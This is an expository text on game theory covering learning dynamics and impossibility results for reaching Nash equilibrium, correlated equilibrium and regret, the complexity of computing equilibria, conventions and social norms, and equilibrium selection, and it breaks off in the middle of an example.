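These failures might be faults of particular rules. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that a whole class of rules fails. A rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and on the player's own payoffs, but not on anyone else's payoffs:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = F_i(x; u_i).$$

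Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules that do not change over time, in games that each have a single equilibrium. A rule succeeds if the equilibrium is a rest point, every path converges to it, and small deviations from it die out at an exponential rate. Hart and Mas-Colell describe a game and show that no uncoupled rule succeeds in all the games close to it. The theorem does not assume that players move towards better actions or are rational in any other way.

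In one version of the proof, three players sit in a circle, and each chooses Head or Tail and wants to differ from the next player. Player $i$ gets $a_i$ for showing Head when the next player shows Tail, 1 for showing Tail when the next player shows Head, and 0 for a match. In equilibrium each player must make the previous player indifferent between Head and Tail, so player 1's probability of Head is $a_3/(1 + a_3)$, which depends only on player 3's payoffs. In the basic game every $a_i$ is 1 and all three probabilities are one half.

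Suppose players 2 and 3 are at one half and player 1 is at 0.51. In the basic game, player 1 should return to one half. But if $a_3$ were about 1.04, the profile would be an equilibrium and player 1 should stay. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule that keeps player 1 at 0.51 in the second game must also do so in the basic game. So near the equilibrium of the basic game, no player's own deviation causes that player to move back.

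The contradiction comes from the matrix of derivatives of the three players' rates of change with respect to the three probabilities. Its diagonal entries are all zero, so its eigenvalues, which determine whether small deviations grow or shrink, sum to zero. For all deviations to die out, every eigenvalue would need a negative real part, which would make the sum negative. Some deviations therefore do not die out, although the theorem requires that they all do.

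In this setting, players observe everyone's strategies and know their own payoffs. Aumann and Brandenburger showed that rational players with this knowledge are in equilibrium, but Hart and Mas-Colell showed that the same information may not be enough for players to reach equilibrium. Their theorem does not apply to zero-sum games, in which players can infer their opponent's payoffs from their own.

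It also depends on players reacting only to the current strategies. According to *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025), uncoupled rules that track additional quantities, for instance to anticipate how the others' strategies will change, can learn the equilibrium of the three-player game.

### Random search with memory

Players can also succeed by experimenting at random. The difficulty is that no player can recognize an equilibrium alone, because that requires knowing whether the others are satisfied too. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, solved this for pure equilibria with a rule that uses only the last two rounds:

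- If everyone did the same thing in both rounds, and your action is a best response to the others', repeat it.
- Otherwise choose an action at random.

When the players repeat a profile that is an equilibrium, everyone is satisfied and nobody moves again. Otherwise at least one player is dissatisfied and the search continues. If the game has a pure equilibrium, the players have some chance, from any situation, of reaching one and repeating it by luck, so they eventually stop at one.

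Remembering only one round is not enough in general for players to reach an equilibrium. A player who is already choosing a best response must keep the same action, because the player does not know the others' payoffs and the current profile could be the only equilibrium. In some games this leaves too few players free to change actions, and they never reach the equilibrium.

For mixed equilibria, players can repeat longer blocks of actions and test whether the frequencies in a block are approximately in equilibrium. If their memory is long enough, the frequencies of play converge to an approximate equilibrium. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had earlier shown that players can stay close to equilibrium most of the time if each forms a hypothesis about the others' behaviour, tests it against what they do, and replaces it with a randomly chosen one if it fails. In a later version, players watch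 only their own payoffs and need not know that they have opponents.

The two-round rule can take a very long time to reach equilibrium. Suppose ten players with two actions each use it in a game with one pure equilibrium. There are 1,024 profiles, and the players must find the right one by chance and then repeat it by chance, which takes about a million rounds on average. With twenty players, it takes about a trillion. No uncoupled rule can avoid this kind of growth in every game. Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour proved in 2010 that, in the worst case, the amount of information players must exchange through their actions to reach an equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players.

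It is also doubtful whether such a search counts as learning. Hart and Mas-Colell note that it depends on players being free to try any action, even ones that are obviously bad at the time. In the three-player circle, forbidding players only their currently worst action prevents them from reaching the equilibrium.

### Correlated equilibrium and regret

Sensible rules of adjustment do reach a weaker kind of equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution $\pi$ over action profiles that satisfies the following condition. Suppose a mediator draws a profile from $\pi$ and privately tells each player their own part of it. If the others follow their instructions, nobody gains by disobeying. For every player $i$, every action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$,

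$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \pi(a_i, a_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\bigr] \ge 0.$$

A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent. Correlation can raise the players' expected payoffs. In Hawk–Dove, suppose the mediator chooses with equal probability among (Dove, Dove), (Dove, Hawk) and (Hawk, Dove). A player told to play Hawk knows that the other will play Dove, so obeying gives 4 instead of 3. A player told to play Dove thinks the other is equally likely to play either action, so both choices give 2 on average. Each player expects 8/3, more than the 2.5 they would get by tossing a coin to decide who plays Hawk and who plays Dove.

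In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players must choose whether to follow the mediator before hearing their instruction. The condition is then that no fixed action does better on average than obeying:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\bigl[u_i(a) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\bigr] \ge 0.$$

Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker requirement than correlated equilibrium. Suppose that in Bach or Stravinsky, player 1 can also take a taxi to Stravinsky for a fare worth 0.5. Half the time both players go to Bach, and the other half both go to Stravinsky, player 1 by taxi. Player 1 averages 1.25, compared with 1 from always going to Bach and 0.5 from always walking to Stravinsky. Player 2 has no better fixed action either, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because player 1 would do better to walk when told to take the taxi.

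Players who learn from regret don't need a mediator. A player's external regret for an action is how much more they would have earned per round by always playing it while the others' actions stayed the same. If $\pi$ is the frequencies of past profiles, this regret is the left side of the coarse condition with its sign reversed. So if all players' external regrets fall to zero or below, the frequencies of play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues call this a folk result. Under one rule that reduces regret in this way, a player chooses each action with a probability that increases exponentially with the total payoff it would have earned so far, and adjusts more cautiously as time passes.

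Internal regret measures how much a player would have gained by replacing every past use of one action, such as taking the taxi, with another, such as walking. These gains correspond to the inequalities that define a correlated equilibrium, so if all the gains vanish, play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Foster and Rakesh Vohra found rules that achieve this in 1997. Under a rule that Hart and Mas-Colell published in 2000, a player usually repeats their last action, but switches to another with a probability proportional to their regret for not having used that other action instead.

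These rules are uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) comment that "there must be some coordination either in the equilibrium concept or in the dynamic". A Nash equilibrium requires players' actions to be independent, but players who respond to a shared history coordinate through it, so their actions need not be.

In two-person zero-sum games, vanishing external regret does lead the frequencies to a Nash equilibrium. In the limit, player 1's average payoff is at least as high as any action would earn against player 2's frequencies, and no higher than any of player 2's actions would give player 1 against player 1's frequencies. Neither player can therefore gain by departing from their frequencies. But this again concerns averages. Milionis and colleagues cite research in which players' day-to-day strategies cycle, diverge or become chaotic even though their regret vanishes. For a standard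 family of no-regret rules, no equilibrium in which anyone randomizes is asymptotically stable.

### The impossibility theorem of 2023

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem leaves open whether a rule could succeed by using everyone's payoffs. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that in some games even such rules fail, if we require them to converge in a strong sense. Their example is a game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published in 1986:

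| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game has six pure equilibria: (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 1). Each differs from the next, and the last from the first, in only one player's action, and that player is indifferent between the two actions. Every mixture of two neighbouring equilibria is therefore also an equilibrium, and together these equilibria form a closed loop.

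The theorem concerns deterministic, continuous rules that leave players where they are at every equilibrium. A rule converges in the required sense if some continuous quantity falls whenever players are out of equilibrium and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. Such a rule would draw the whole space of mixed profiles into an arbitrarily narrow band around the loop of equilibria without moving the loop. That is impossible because the loop has a hole in the middle and the space of profiles does not. Similarly, nobody can push a rubber sheet entirely to its rim without tearing it if the rim is nailed down.

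The theorem rules out making the whole set of equilibria stable and attracting, but it does not rule out reaching an equilibrium from every starting point. The 2023 paper discusses a rule on a disc that fixes every point of the rim and moves every other point straight up. All paths end on the rim, so if the rim is the set of equilibria, every starting point leads to one. But the equilibria at the bottom are unstable, because a slight push inward sends the players across the disc to the top. In their 2022 preprint, Milionis and colleagues described the result more strongly, as showing that some starting points never lead to an equilibrium.

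The loop comes from ties in payoffs, which almost all games lack. Milionis and colleagues show that in a nondegenerate game a trivial rule passes the test. It picks one equilibrium and moves players straight towards it, slowing to a stop at any other. However, approximate equilibria also form a ring in all games close enough to the example, so the impossibility extends to a set of games with positive volume if the rule must leave players in place at every approximate equilibrium.

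In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) found the same obstacle in games with continuous actions. Researchers studying these games often look only for profiles at which no small change improves a player's payoff at first order. The paper constructs a zero-sum game with quadratic payoffs in which these profiles form a six-sided loop and one separate point. Its theorem also covers learning rules that change over time and many with a finite memory. It does not apply to randomized or discontinuous rules, or to rules that converge to one selected point.

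### The difficulty of computing an equilibrium

The trivial rule requires players to know an equilibrium in advance, and finding one can be very hard. Computer scientists measure the difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in the early 1990s. A typical problem involves an enormous network of arrows in which each point has at most one arrow in and one out. We know one point where a path begins, and a short program tells us each point's neighbours. The path must end somewhere, so there is at least one other endpoint, and the task is to find one. Following the path always works but may take exponentially many steps. The Lemke–Howson paths have this form.

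Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means that it is in the class PPAD and that a fast method for it would give one for every other problem in the class. A method is fast if its number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved PPAD-completeness in 2006 for games with several players, where the task is to find a close approximation, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two players. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists, though nobody has proved it. Finding a correlated equilibrium is much easier, because the conditions are linear inequalities, which standard algorithms solve quickly.

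Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, and this may limit how quickly players can learn one. A computer can simulate a population whose members follow simple rules. If the population reached equilibrium within a polynomial number of rounds in every game, the simulation would be a fast method for every problem in PPAD. If there is no such method, then in some large games any population of this kind will take impractically long to reach equilibrium or never reach it, even though economists often respond to hardness results by saying that players will get there eventually. This argument doesn't limit what people can learn in a game with a few actions or show which games are hard, but it undermines the general claim that an equilibrium predicts behaviour just because one exists.

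A population might still follow a simple rule that converges very slowly. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) conjecture that players cannot quickly compute each step of a rule that converges in every game, however slowly, unless all PPAD problems have fast solutions. The proof is short for the rule that heads straight for an equilibrium, because a single step reveals a line that contains an equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues show how to quickly find an equilibrium on a given line.

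They also proved a weaker result for other rules. If players could quickly compute both each step and a quantity that always improves along the way, every PPAD problem would also be solvable by repeated local improvement, which most computer scientists doubt. The full conjecture remains open. Biggar and colleagues explain that it may be hard to settle because checking a rule's next step at a limited number of points cannot show whether the rule converges.

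### Games with helpful structure

These negative results all concern rules that must work in every game, and many economic models have features that make learning easier. In the Cournot duopoly with costs of 30 per unit, if each firm responds to its rival's last output, each round halves their distance from the equilibrium. Each step of deduction did the same, but here neither firm needs to know the other's costs. The price game with strategic complements has two equilibria, at prices of 16 and 24. If both firms start at the lowest price of 8, they raise it to 16, and if both start at 32, they cut it to 24.

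Even when a game's structure favors convergence, whether play converges can depend on the learning rule. With a third identical firm in the Cournot market, a firm's best response when the others each produce $y$ is $45 - y$. If all three firms start at 30 and respond to the others' latest output, they alternate between 15 and 30 forever. If they respond to average past output instead, as in fictitious play, they approach the equilibrium of 22.5 each.

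Pure equilibria can be easy to reach even in games with no special structure. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, call a game connected if, from any profile that is not an equilibrium, players can reach every pure equilibrium by switching to best responses one at a time. In a connected game, players reach a pure equilibrium if each sometimes repeats their last action and sometimes switches to a best response. Among games without ties that have a pure equilibrium, the connected share approaches 100% as the number of players grows. With very many actions, it is about 98.7% for three players and 99.998% for four. For two players, it falls to zero as the number of actions grows.

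Many games have no pure equilibrium, and Johnston and colleagues' proof that players eventually reach one doesn't bound how long this takes. It can take a long time even in congestion games, where every improving switch lowers a potential function. In 2004 Alex Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar constructed congestion games in which, from some starting points, every sequence of improving switches that ends in equilibrium is exponentially long.

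Learning can also rule out some equilibria in congestion games. Theorists have built examples to show how much worse an equilibrium can be than the best outcome for the group. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that in standard examples of this kind, the worst pure equilibrium is a saddle point of the potential, so players who learn by small adjustments move away from it after a slight disturbance.

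## Equilibrium as a convention or social norm

Osborne describes an equilibrium as a stable "social norm", meaning that nobody wishes to depart from it while everyone else keeps to it. Such a norm need not be fair. Suppose that in Bach or Stravinsky men always take one role and women the other. Osborne points out that two norms are then stable. Either every couple goes to the concert men prefer, or every couple goes to the one women prefer. Either way, one sex gets a payoff of 2 from every outing and the other gets 1. The norm need not be efficient either. If two farmers share a pasture and each gains by grazing more sheep whatever the other does, both graze too many and ruin it.

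Philosophers and social scientists usually use "convention" and "norm" more narrowly than "equilibrium", and they disagree about what else an equilibrium needs to qualify as either.

### The side of the road

Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left. Their neighbours in Norway and Finland drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. But a driver who moved to the right alone would have met oncoming traffic head-on, so the government had to move everyone at once. Early on Sunday 3 September 1967, the few drivers on the roads stopped at 4.50, crossed to the right, and drove on at 5.00.

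Suppose that two drivers who meet get 2 each if both keep right, 1 each if both keep left, and 0 if they clash. Keeping right and keeping left are both strict equilibria, although keeping left is worse for everyone. An equilibrium is arguably not stable if a group can profitably leave it together. If a share $s$ of drivers moved from left to right, each of them would average $2s$ instead of 1, so they would gain only if they made up more than half of all drivers. At (Hare, Hare), by contrast, two hunters can gain by agreeing to switch together.

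The equilibrium condition does not distinguish between these two patterns, but how long a norm lasts also depends on how many people would have to move together and whether anyone can organize them. The Swedish government could organize such a move, even though about 83% of voters had opposed the change in a 1955 referendum.

### Lewis's definition of convention

People follow many conventions that nobody agreed on, including those of language. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), used game theory to explain how this is possible. One of his examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where local telephone calls used to end without warning after three minutes. If both people called back, both found the line busy, and if both waited, nobody called. Residents came to follow the rule that the original caller calls back while the other person waits.

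The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's refined definition, which has four main requirements:

- **A coordination problem.** People's interests largely coincide, and the situation has at least two strict equilibria of a special kind, which Lewis calls coordination equilibria. In a coordination equilibrium, nobody would do better if any one person acted differently, whether that person is themselves or someone else. Nash's condition covers only a player's own deviation.
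- **An alternative.** Some other rule would have served. If people in Oberlin had expected the person who received the call to ring back, each of them would have wanted to keep to that rule instead. Conventions are arbitrary in this sense.
- **Mutual expectations.** People follow the rule and expect one another to follow it. As long as all but one do so, everyone prefers that the last person does too. Lewis's final version allows occasional exceptions.
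- **Common knowledge.** Everyone knows all of this, knows that the others know it, and so on. Otherwise, each driver might keep right in the belief that all the others do so from blind habit and would continue whatever they expected.

According to Lewis, the expectations usually come from precedent. Someone who has driven around the United States and always seen cars on the right expects the next driver to keep right. They can also infer that the next driver has had the same experience, even if the two have never seen the same cars. The steady-state interpretation requires only the first inference, from past behavior to expected behavior.

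Critics have attacked both requirements for a convention, common knowledge and awareness of an alternative. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that they still speak it by convention. The critics have a good case if the aim is to explain why a pattern persists, because a driver who knows which side of the road other people use already has enough reason to use it too.

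### Equilibria that are not conventions

Many equilibria fail Lewis's test. The table compares a player's payoff in an equilibrium with that player's payoff if only the other player deviated.

| Equilibrium | Payoff in equilibrium | Payoff if only the other deviated |
|---|---|---|
| Both drivers keep left | 1 | 0 |
| (Fink, Fink) | 1 | 3 |
| (Dove, Hawk), for the Dove | 1 | 3 |
| (Hare, Hare) | 3 | 3 |

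Lewis used the Prisoner's Dilemma to show that an equilibrium need not be a coordination equilibrium. Each suspect would be much better off if the other stayed quiet. The game also has no alternative equilibrium.

Robert Sugden rejects the requirement that a convention solve a coordination problem, because it excludes rules that he regards as conventions of property. One such rule, in Hawk–Dove, is that owners fight for their territory and visitors give way. This rule does not meet the requirement because a visitor who gives way would prefer the owner to give way too.

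In the Stag Hunt, (Hare, Hare) is a strict equilibrium, and neither hunter would gain if the other switched, so it is a coordination equilibrium. But the refined definition of a convention requires each person to prefer that the last person conform if everyone else does, and a hunter of hares doesn't care what the other hunter does, so hunting hares is not a convention. Lewis also requires a convention to have an alternative that could itself be a convention. Hunting the stag fails this requirement because its only alternative is hunting hares. Seumas Miller finds it obvious that hunting the stag could be a convention, and concludes that Lewis was wrong to require a conventional alternative.

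Conventions in Lewis's sense need little enforcement, because following them is in each person's interest. Other rules, such as keeping promises and sharing fairly, often require people to give something up.

### Norms that change the payoffs

In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit classified norms by the situations that call for them. Coordination norms help people who want to match one another's actions, as drivers do. Prisoner's Dilemma norms keep people at an outcome that they all prefer to the equilibrium but that each is tempted to leave. Her example is two soldiers at separate mortar posts. They can hold off the enemy if both stay, but each is safer running away, whatever the other does. Military discipline and a sense of honour can keep them at their posts. Norms of partiality protect people who are already better off, as rules of property and inheritance may do.

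In *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, Hindriks (2021) credits Ullmann-Margalit and Cristina Bicchieri with the idea that a sufficiently severe sanction turns a dilemma into a coordination game. Only some sanctions have this effect, as one can see from the numbers for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose first that finking reduces a suspect's payoff by a fixed amount $c$. If the other suspect stays quiet, Fink yields $3 - c$ and Quiet yields 2. If the other finks, Fink yields $1 - c$ and Quiet yields 0. In both cases, Fink is better when $c$ is below 1 and Quiet is better when $c$ is above 1. A fixed reduction can therefore make Quiet the dominant action, but it never produces two strict equilibria.

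Now suppose that a cost $k$ falls only on a suspect who finks while the other stays quiet, as guilt or reproach for betraying a loyal partner would. With $k = 2.5$, the game becomes:

| | Quiet | Fink |
|---|---|---|
| **Quiet** | 2, 2 | 0, 0.5 |
| **Fink** | 0.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both (Quiet, Quiet) and (Fink, Fink) are now strict equilibria, as they are whenever $k$ is above 1. If a suspect thinks the other will stay quiet with probability $q$, Quiet yields $2q$ and Fink yields $(3 - k)q + (1 - q)$. Quiet is therefore better when $q$ is above $1/k$, which is 40% here.

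According to Bicchieri (2006) in *The Rules We Live By*, people who follow a norm of cooperation rank mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then betraying a cooperator, then being betrayed. Any $k$ between 2 and 3 gives this ranking.

In Bicchieri's account, a social norm exists in a group if enough members know of a rule and would prefer to follow it if they believed that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it, with or without the threat of a sanction. Members follow the norm only when they hold both beliefs, so a norm can exist even if nobody is seen following it. Bicchieri cites an anthropologist's report that the Ik, a people close to starvation, mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help that they would have to repay.

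Some people do not care about norms and always fink. If those who do care cannot tell which kind of partner they have, and breaking the norm lowers their payoff by 2.5, they will stay quiet only if more than 40% of their potential partners also care about the norm and stay quiet. Bicchieri notes that even a person who starts out cooperating may revert to the original game after meeting a defector.

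If the norm makes the suspects feel guilty enough about betraying each other, (Quiet, Quiet) is an equilibrium of the resulting game. That game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, even if the prison sentences are the same, because the suspects' preferences are different.

This can make the explanation circular. When people follow a norm against their self-interest, a theorist can always add a large enough penalty for violating it and call their behaviour an equilibrium. Bicchieri's account avoids the problem if researchers can measure people's expectations separately. The account predicts that norm followers will stop cooperating when they learn that others have stopped, whereas pure altruists will continue.

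She also proposes an experiment to distinguish norm followers from people who are simply kind. Subjects who cooperate when they expect cooperation learn that their next partner will do the opposite of whatever they do. They must therefore either cooperate and be betrayed or betray a cooperator. Kind people should choose to be betrayed if they don't lose too much by it, while people who only follow the norm have no reason to.

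### Norms upheld by later punishment

Among people who expect to meet again, punishment can sustain cooperation without any change in how they value the outcome of a single play. The threat to fink forever after a betrayal was enough when two people had a 90% chance of playing again after each play. If that chance is $\delta$, staying quiet is at least as good as finking if

$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

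which holds when $\delta$ is at least one half. A milder plan, tit-for-tat, is to stay quiet at first and then copy whatever the other person did last time. With these payoffs, it is an equilibrium for both to use tit-for-tat under the same condition. Sugden's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is two academics who exchange houses every summer. Each would find it easier to leave the other's house in a mess, but keeps it tidy as long as the other does.

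Under either plan, a suspect who finks gains 1 today and, on average, loses at least as much later. If the game is played only once, there is no later loss to deter finking, so these norms are equilibria only of the repeated game.

Even a long relationship may not sustain cooperation if both people know when it will end. Suppose they will meet exactly ten times. Nobody can punish what happens at the tenth meeting, so both fink then. Because they will fink at the tenth meeting whatever happens at the ninth, neither can punish finking at the ninth, so both fink then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting.

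Punishment can also sustain norms that are worse than mutual cooperation. Suppose two people alternate, with one finking and the other staying quiet at each meeting, and both fink from then on if either breaks the pattern. Someone whose turn it is to stay quiet gives up 1 now for the prospect of 3 next time. This is an equilibrium whenever $\delta$ is at least one half, but each person averages about 1.5 per meeting instead of 2. More generally, results called folk theorems show that any pattern in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that gives both players an average of more than 1 can be an equilibrium outcome if they are likely enough to meet again. The fact that punishment sustains a norm is therefore not evidence that the norm benefits the group.

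In these examples, people have a reason to carry out the punishment, because Fink is the best response to someone who finks. Other punishments hurt the person who carries them out. Merchants who refuse to deal with a cheat lose a sale, so they need another reason to refuse, perhaps that other merchants will shun anyone who trades with the cheat.

Travellers tip waiters in towns they will never visit again, which later punishment does not explain. Bicchieri lists three motives for following a norm: fear of sanctions, the wish to please, and acceptance of other people's expectations as reasonable. The first two have little force among strangers who cannot observe one another. She concludes that a norm survives among such strangers only if enough of them accept others' expectations as reasonable.

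### Whether an equilibrium can explain obligation

People who accept a norm think that others ought to follow it, but nothing in the definition of Nash equilibrium requires players to think this. Margaret Gilbert and Andrei Marmor make this objection to Lewis's definition of convention, which refers only to behaviour, preferences and knowledge.

Lewis argues that people ought, other things being equal, to conform to a convention. When a convention is in force, people know that following it serves their own preferences and that the others want them to follow it, and other things being equal, one ought to do what satisfies both oneself and others. People who do not conform can also expect reproach or distrust. Gilbert replies that this shows only that conventions tend to become norms, since rational people could have a convention in Lewis's sense without thinking that anyone ought to follow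 it.

Lewis's argument does not extend to equilibria in general. It applies to driving because other drivers want you to keep to the usual side of the road. At (Fink, Fink), the other suspect would prefer you to break the pattern, so the argument does not imply that you are obliged to keep to it.

Bicchieri distinguishes two meanings of "ought". Drivers ought to keep to the usual side because they risk death otherwise, so this "ought" is advice about how to get what they want. Someone who cuts a cake ought to divide it equally because that is fair, even if nobody is watching and they would like a larger slice. An equilibrium can supply the first kind of "ought" but not the second. Lahno (2016), in *Norms as Equilibria*, doubts that traditional rational choice theory can fully explain the second kind, even in principle.

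Hindriks argues that a norm can exist even if nobody believes in it. In an imaginary dictatorship, citizens must express loyalty to the state whenever an official is present. All secretly condemn the rule, but each thinks the others believe in it, and the penalties for disobeying are severe. Obeying is a best response for each citizen and helps maintain the others' mistaken belief. Equilibrium analysis explains well why such a rule lasts, and it need not assume that the rule is legitimate.

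### Institutions as rules in equilibrium

Suppose Ann telephones Ben, the line goes dead, and Ann calls back. Her action fits both the rule that Ann calls back and the rule that the original caller calls back. If Ben telephones Ann the next day and the line goes dead again, Ann should call back under the first rule and Ben under the second. Lewis noted that any precedent fits countless rules, and that people can follow a precedent only because they tend to notice the same similarities. Further examples also help, because once people have seen many different callers restore their calls, few rules still fit other than the rule that the original caller calls back.

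Hindriks and Guala (2014) conclude in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* that a theory of institutions such as property and money needs both equilibria and rules. An equilibrium explains why people keep doing something, and a rule specifies what to do in the next case. Hindriks and Guala's example is two people who each decide whether to use a piece of land.

| | Use | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Use** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
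| **Leave** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both use the land, they fight. Each pure equilibrium favours one person, and the table gives no basis for choosing between them. But the two can follow the rule "use the land if you got there first, and otherwise leave it". Neither gains by breaking this rule if the other keeps it, and if both are equally likely to arrive first, each gets 1.5 on average.

Hindriks and Guala call the rule an institution because it meets three conditions. People need to coordinate, they base their actions on a shared signal (who came first), and they represent the rule in words or other symbols. (Fink, Fink) fails the first condition, since each suspect does best to fink whatever the other does. The speckled wood butterfly's behavior fails the third. A male that occupies a patch of sunlight nearly always drives off an intruder after a brief contest, so the butterflies follow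 the same pattern as the landholders. But only people can decide to replace it with another rule, such as allocating land by lot or by age.

Words such as "property" make these rules easier to use. The philosopher John Searle holds that institutions depend on rules that create a new status, such as rules that make certain pieces of paper count as money. Hindriks and Guala reply that the rule about land can be split into two statements, that the first person to occupy land owns it and that the owner may use it. Together, these statements require the same behaviour as the original rule, so in their view the word "owns" is a convenient label and adds no new kind of rule.

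Binmore (2015), in *Institutions, rules and equilibria*, defends Nash equilibrium as the right concept for institutions, whereas Hindriks and Guala use correlated equilibrium. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because if the game includes who arrived first and each person's strategy can depend on it, the rule about land is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of that larger game.

A written rule that is not in equilibrium may have little effect. A French law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers had still not been repealed in 2010, long after officials had stopped enforcing it. On some American highways, the official speed limit is 65 miles per hour, but most drivers treat 75 as the limit. Hindriks and Guala suggest that this could be an equilibrium because the police ignore small violations, which are not worth pursuing, and fine drivers who go much faster. Drivers then have little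 reason either to slow down to 65 or to exceed 75.

The official limit still matters in this case, because it gives drivers and police a common reference point. Hindriks (2021) argues that a rule can also govern a practice without everyone complying. For example, dinner guests may all know that they are supposed to bring a bottle of wine, and feel some pressure to do so, yet many arrive without one. The rule explains why those who come empty-handed apologize, but an observer who recorded only what the guests brought would miss it.

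## Which of several equilibria a population settles on

The equilibrium condition does not determine whether drivers will keep left or right, or whether hunters will pursue stags or hares. Game theorists first tried to rule out some equilibria by adding requirements to the definition. Later they asked which equilibrium people would reach if they were slightly unsure of the payoffs or occasionally made mistakes. Experimenters also watched groups settle on an equilibrium.

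### Equilibria that small mistakes destroy

The sixth example in Nash's 1951 paper shows why one might add a requirement.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both (A, A) and (B, B) are equilibria. At (B, B) each player gets 0 and would still get 0 after switching alone. But if player 2 chooses A by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$, player 1 expects $\varepsilon$ from A and 0 from B, so A is better however small $\varepsilon$ is. Nash described (B, B) as unstable.

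In 1975 Reinhard Selten turned the idea into a general test. An equilibrium $\alpha$ is trembling-hand perfect if some sequence of profiles $\alpha^1, \alpha^2, \dots$ approaches $\alpha$, every player gives every action positive probability in each of these profiles, and

$$\alpha_i \text{ is a best response to } \alpha^k_{-i} \text{ for every player } i \text{ and every } k.$$

At the Nobel seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published, Harsanyi explained that Selten wanted to exclude equilibria that satisfy Nash's definition but contain irrational strategies. Every finite game has an equilibrium that meets Selten's stricter requirement. If each player must use every action with at least some small probability, Nash's argument still shows that this restricted game has an equilibrium. As the minimum probability shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria converges, and its limit meets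 the requirement.

Two odd equilibria from earlier examples do not survive if players occasionally make mistakes. In the voting example, everyone votes for the candidate the majority dislikes. A vote then matters only if other people's mistakes produce a tie, and in that case members of the majority would do better to vote for their own candidate. In the entry game, the newcomer stays out because the established firm is likely to fight. But if the newcomer entered by mistake, the firm would get 1 by yielding and 0 by fighting, so only (Enter, Yield) survives.

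The test eliminates none of the equilibria in the Stag Hunt. A hunter's best response changes only when the probability that the other chooses Stag crosses 3/4, so small mistakes upset neither pure equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium also passes, because it already gives both actions positive probability. More demanding tests do not help to choose between the pure equilibria, because both are strict and, as Weidenholzer (2010) points out in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, no refinement of Nash equilibrium can discard a strict equilibrium.

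Research on refinements has continued mainly for games in which players move in sequence. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, start from three axioms, one about reasoning backwards from the end of the game and two about ignoring irrelevant strategies and players. They prove that in almost all such games, any method that satisfies the axioms selects sets of equilibria that contain a "stable" set. Roughly, a set is stable if some equilibrium remains close to it whatever small mistakes the players make. Each strict equilibrium is a stable set by itself, so the axioms do not determine whether the hunters pursue the stag or the hares.

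### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten proposed two criteria for choosing among equilibria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In the Stag Hunt this is (Stag, Stag), where each hunter gets 4 instead of 3.

Risk dominance compares what the players would lose by deviating alone from each equilibrium. Each hunter would lose 1 at (Stag, Stag) and 3 at (Hare, Hare), so the products of the two hunters' losses are 1 and 9. (Hare, Hare) is risk-dominant because its product is larger. Multiplying the losses, rather than adding them, keeps the comparison independent of the units of each player's payoffs.

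The same comparison can be made in terms of confidence. To choose Stag, a hunter needs to be more than 75% sure that the other will choose Stag, but to choose Hare, a hunter needs to be only more than 25% sure that the other will choose Hare. In any two-by-two game with two strict equilibria, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if the levels of confidence the two players need to play their parts in it add up to less than 100%. When the players are in symmetric positions, the risk-dominant action is the best response to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. Against such an opponent, Stag yields 2 on average and Hare yields 3.

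Risk dominance can also decide between equilibria that the players rank differently. Nash's fifth example has these payoffs:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| **B** | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

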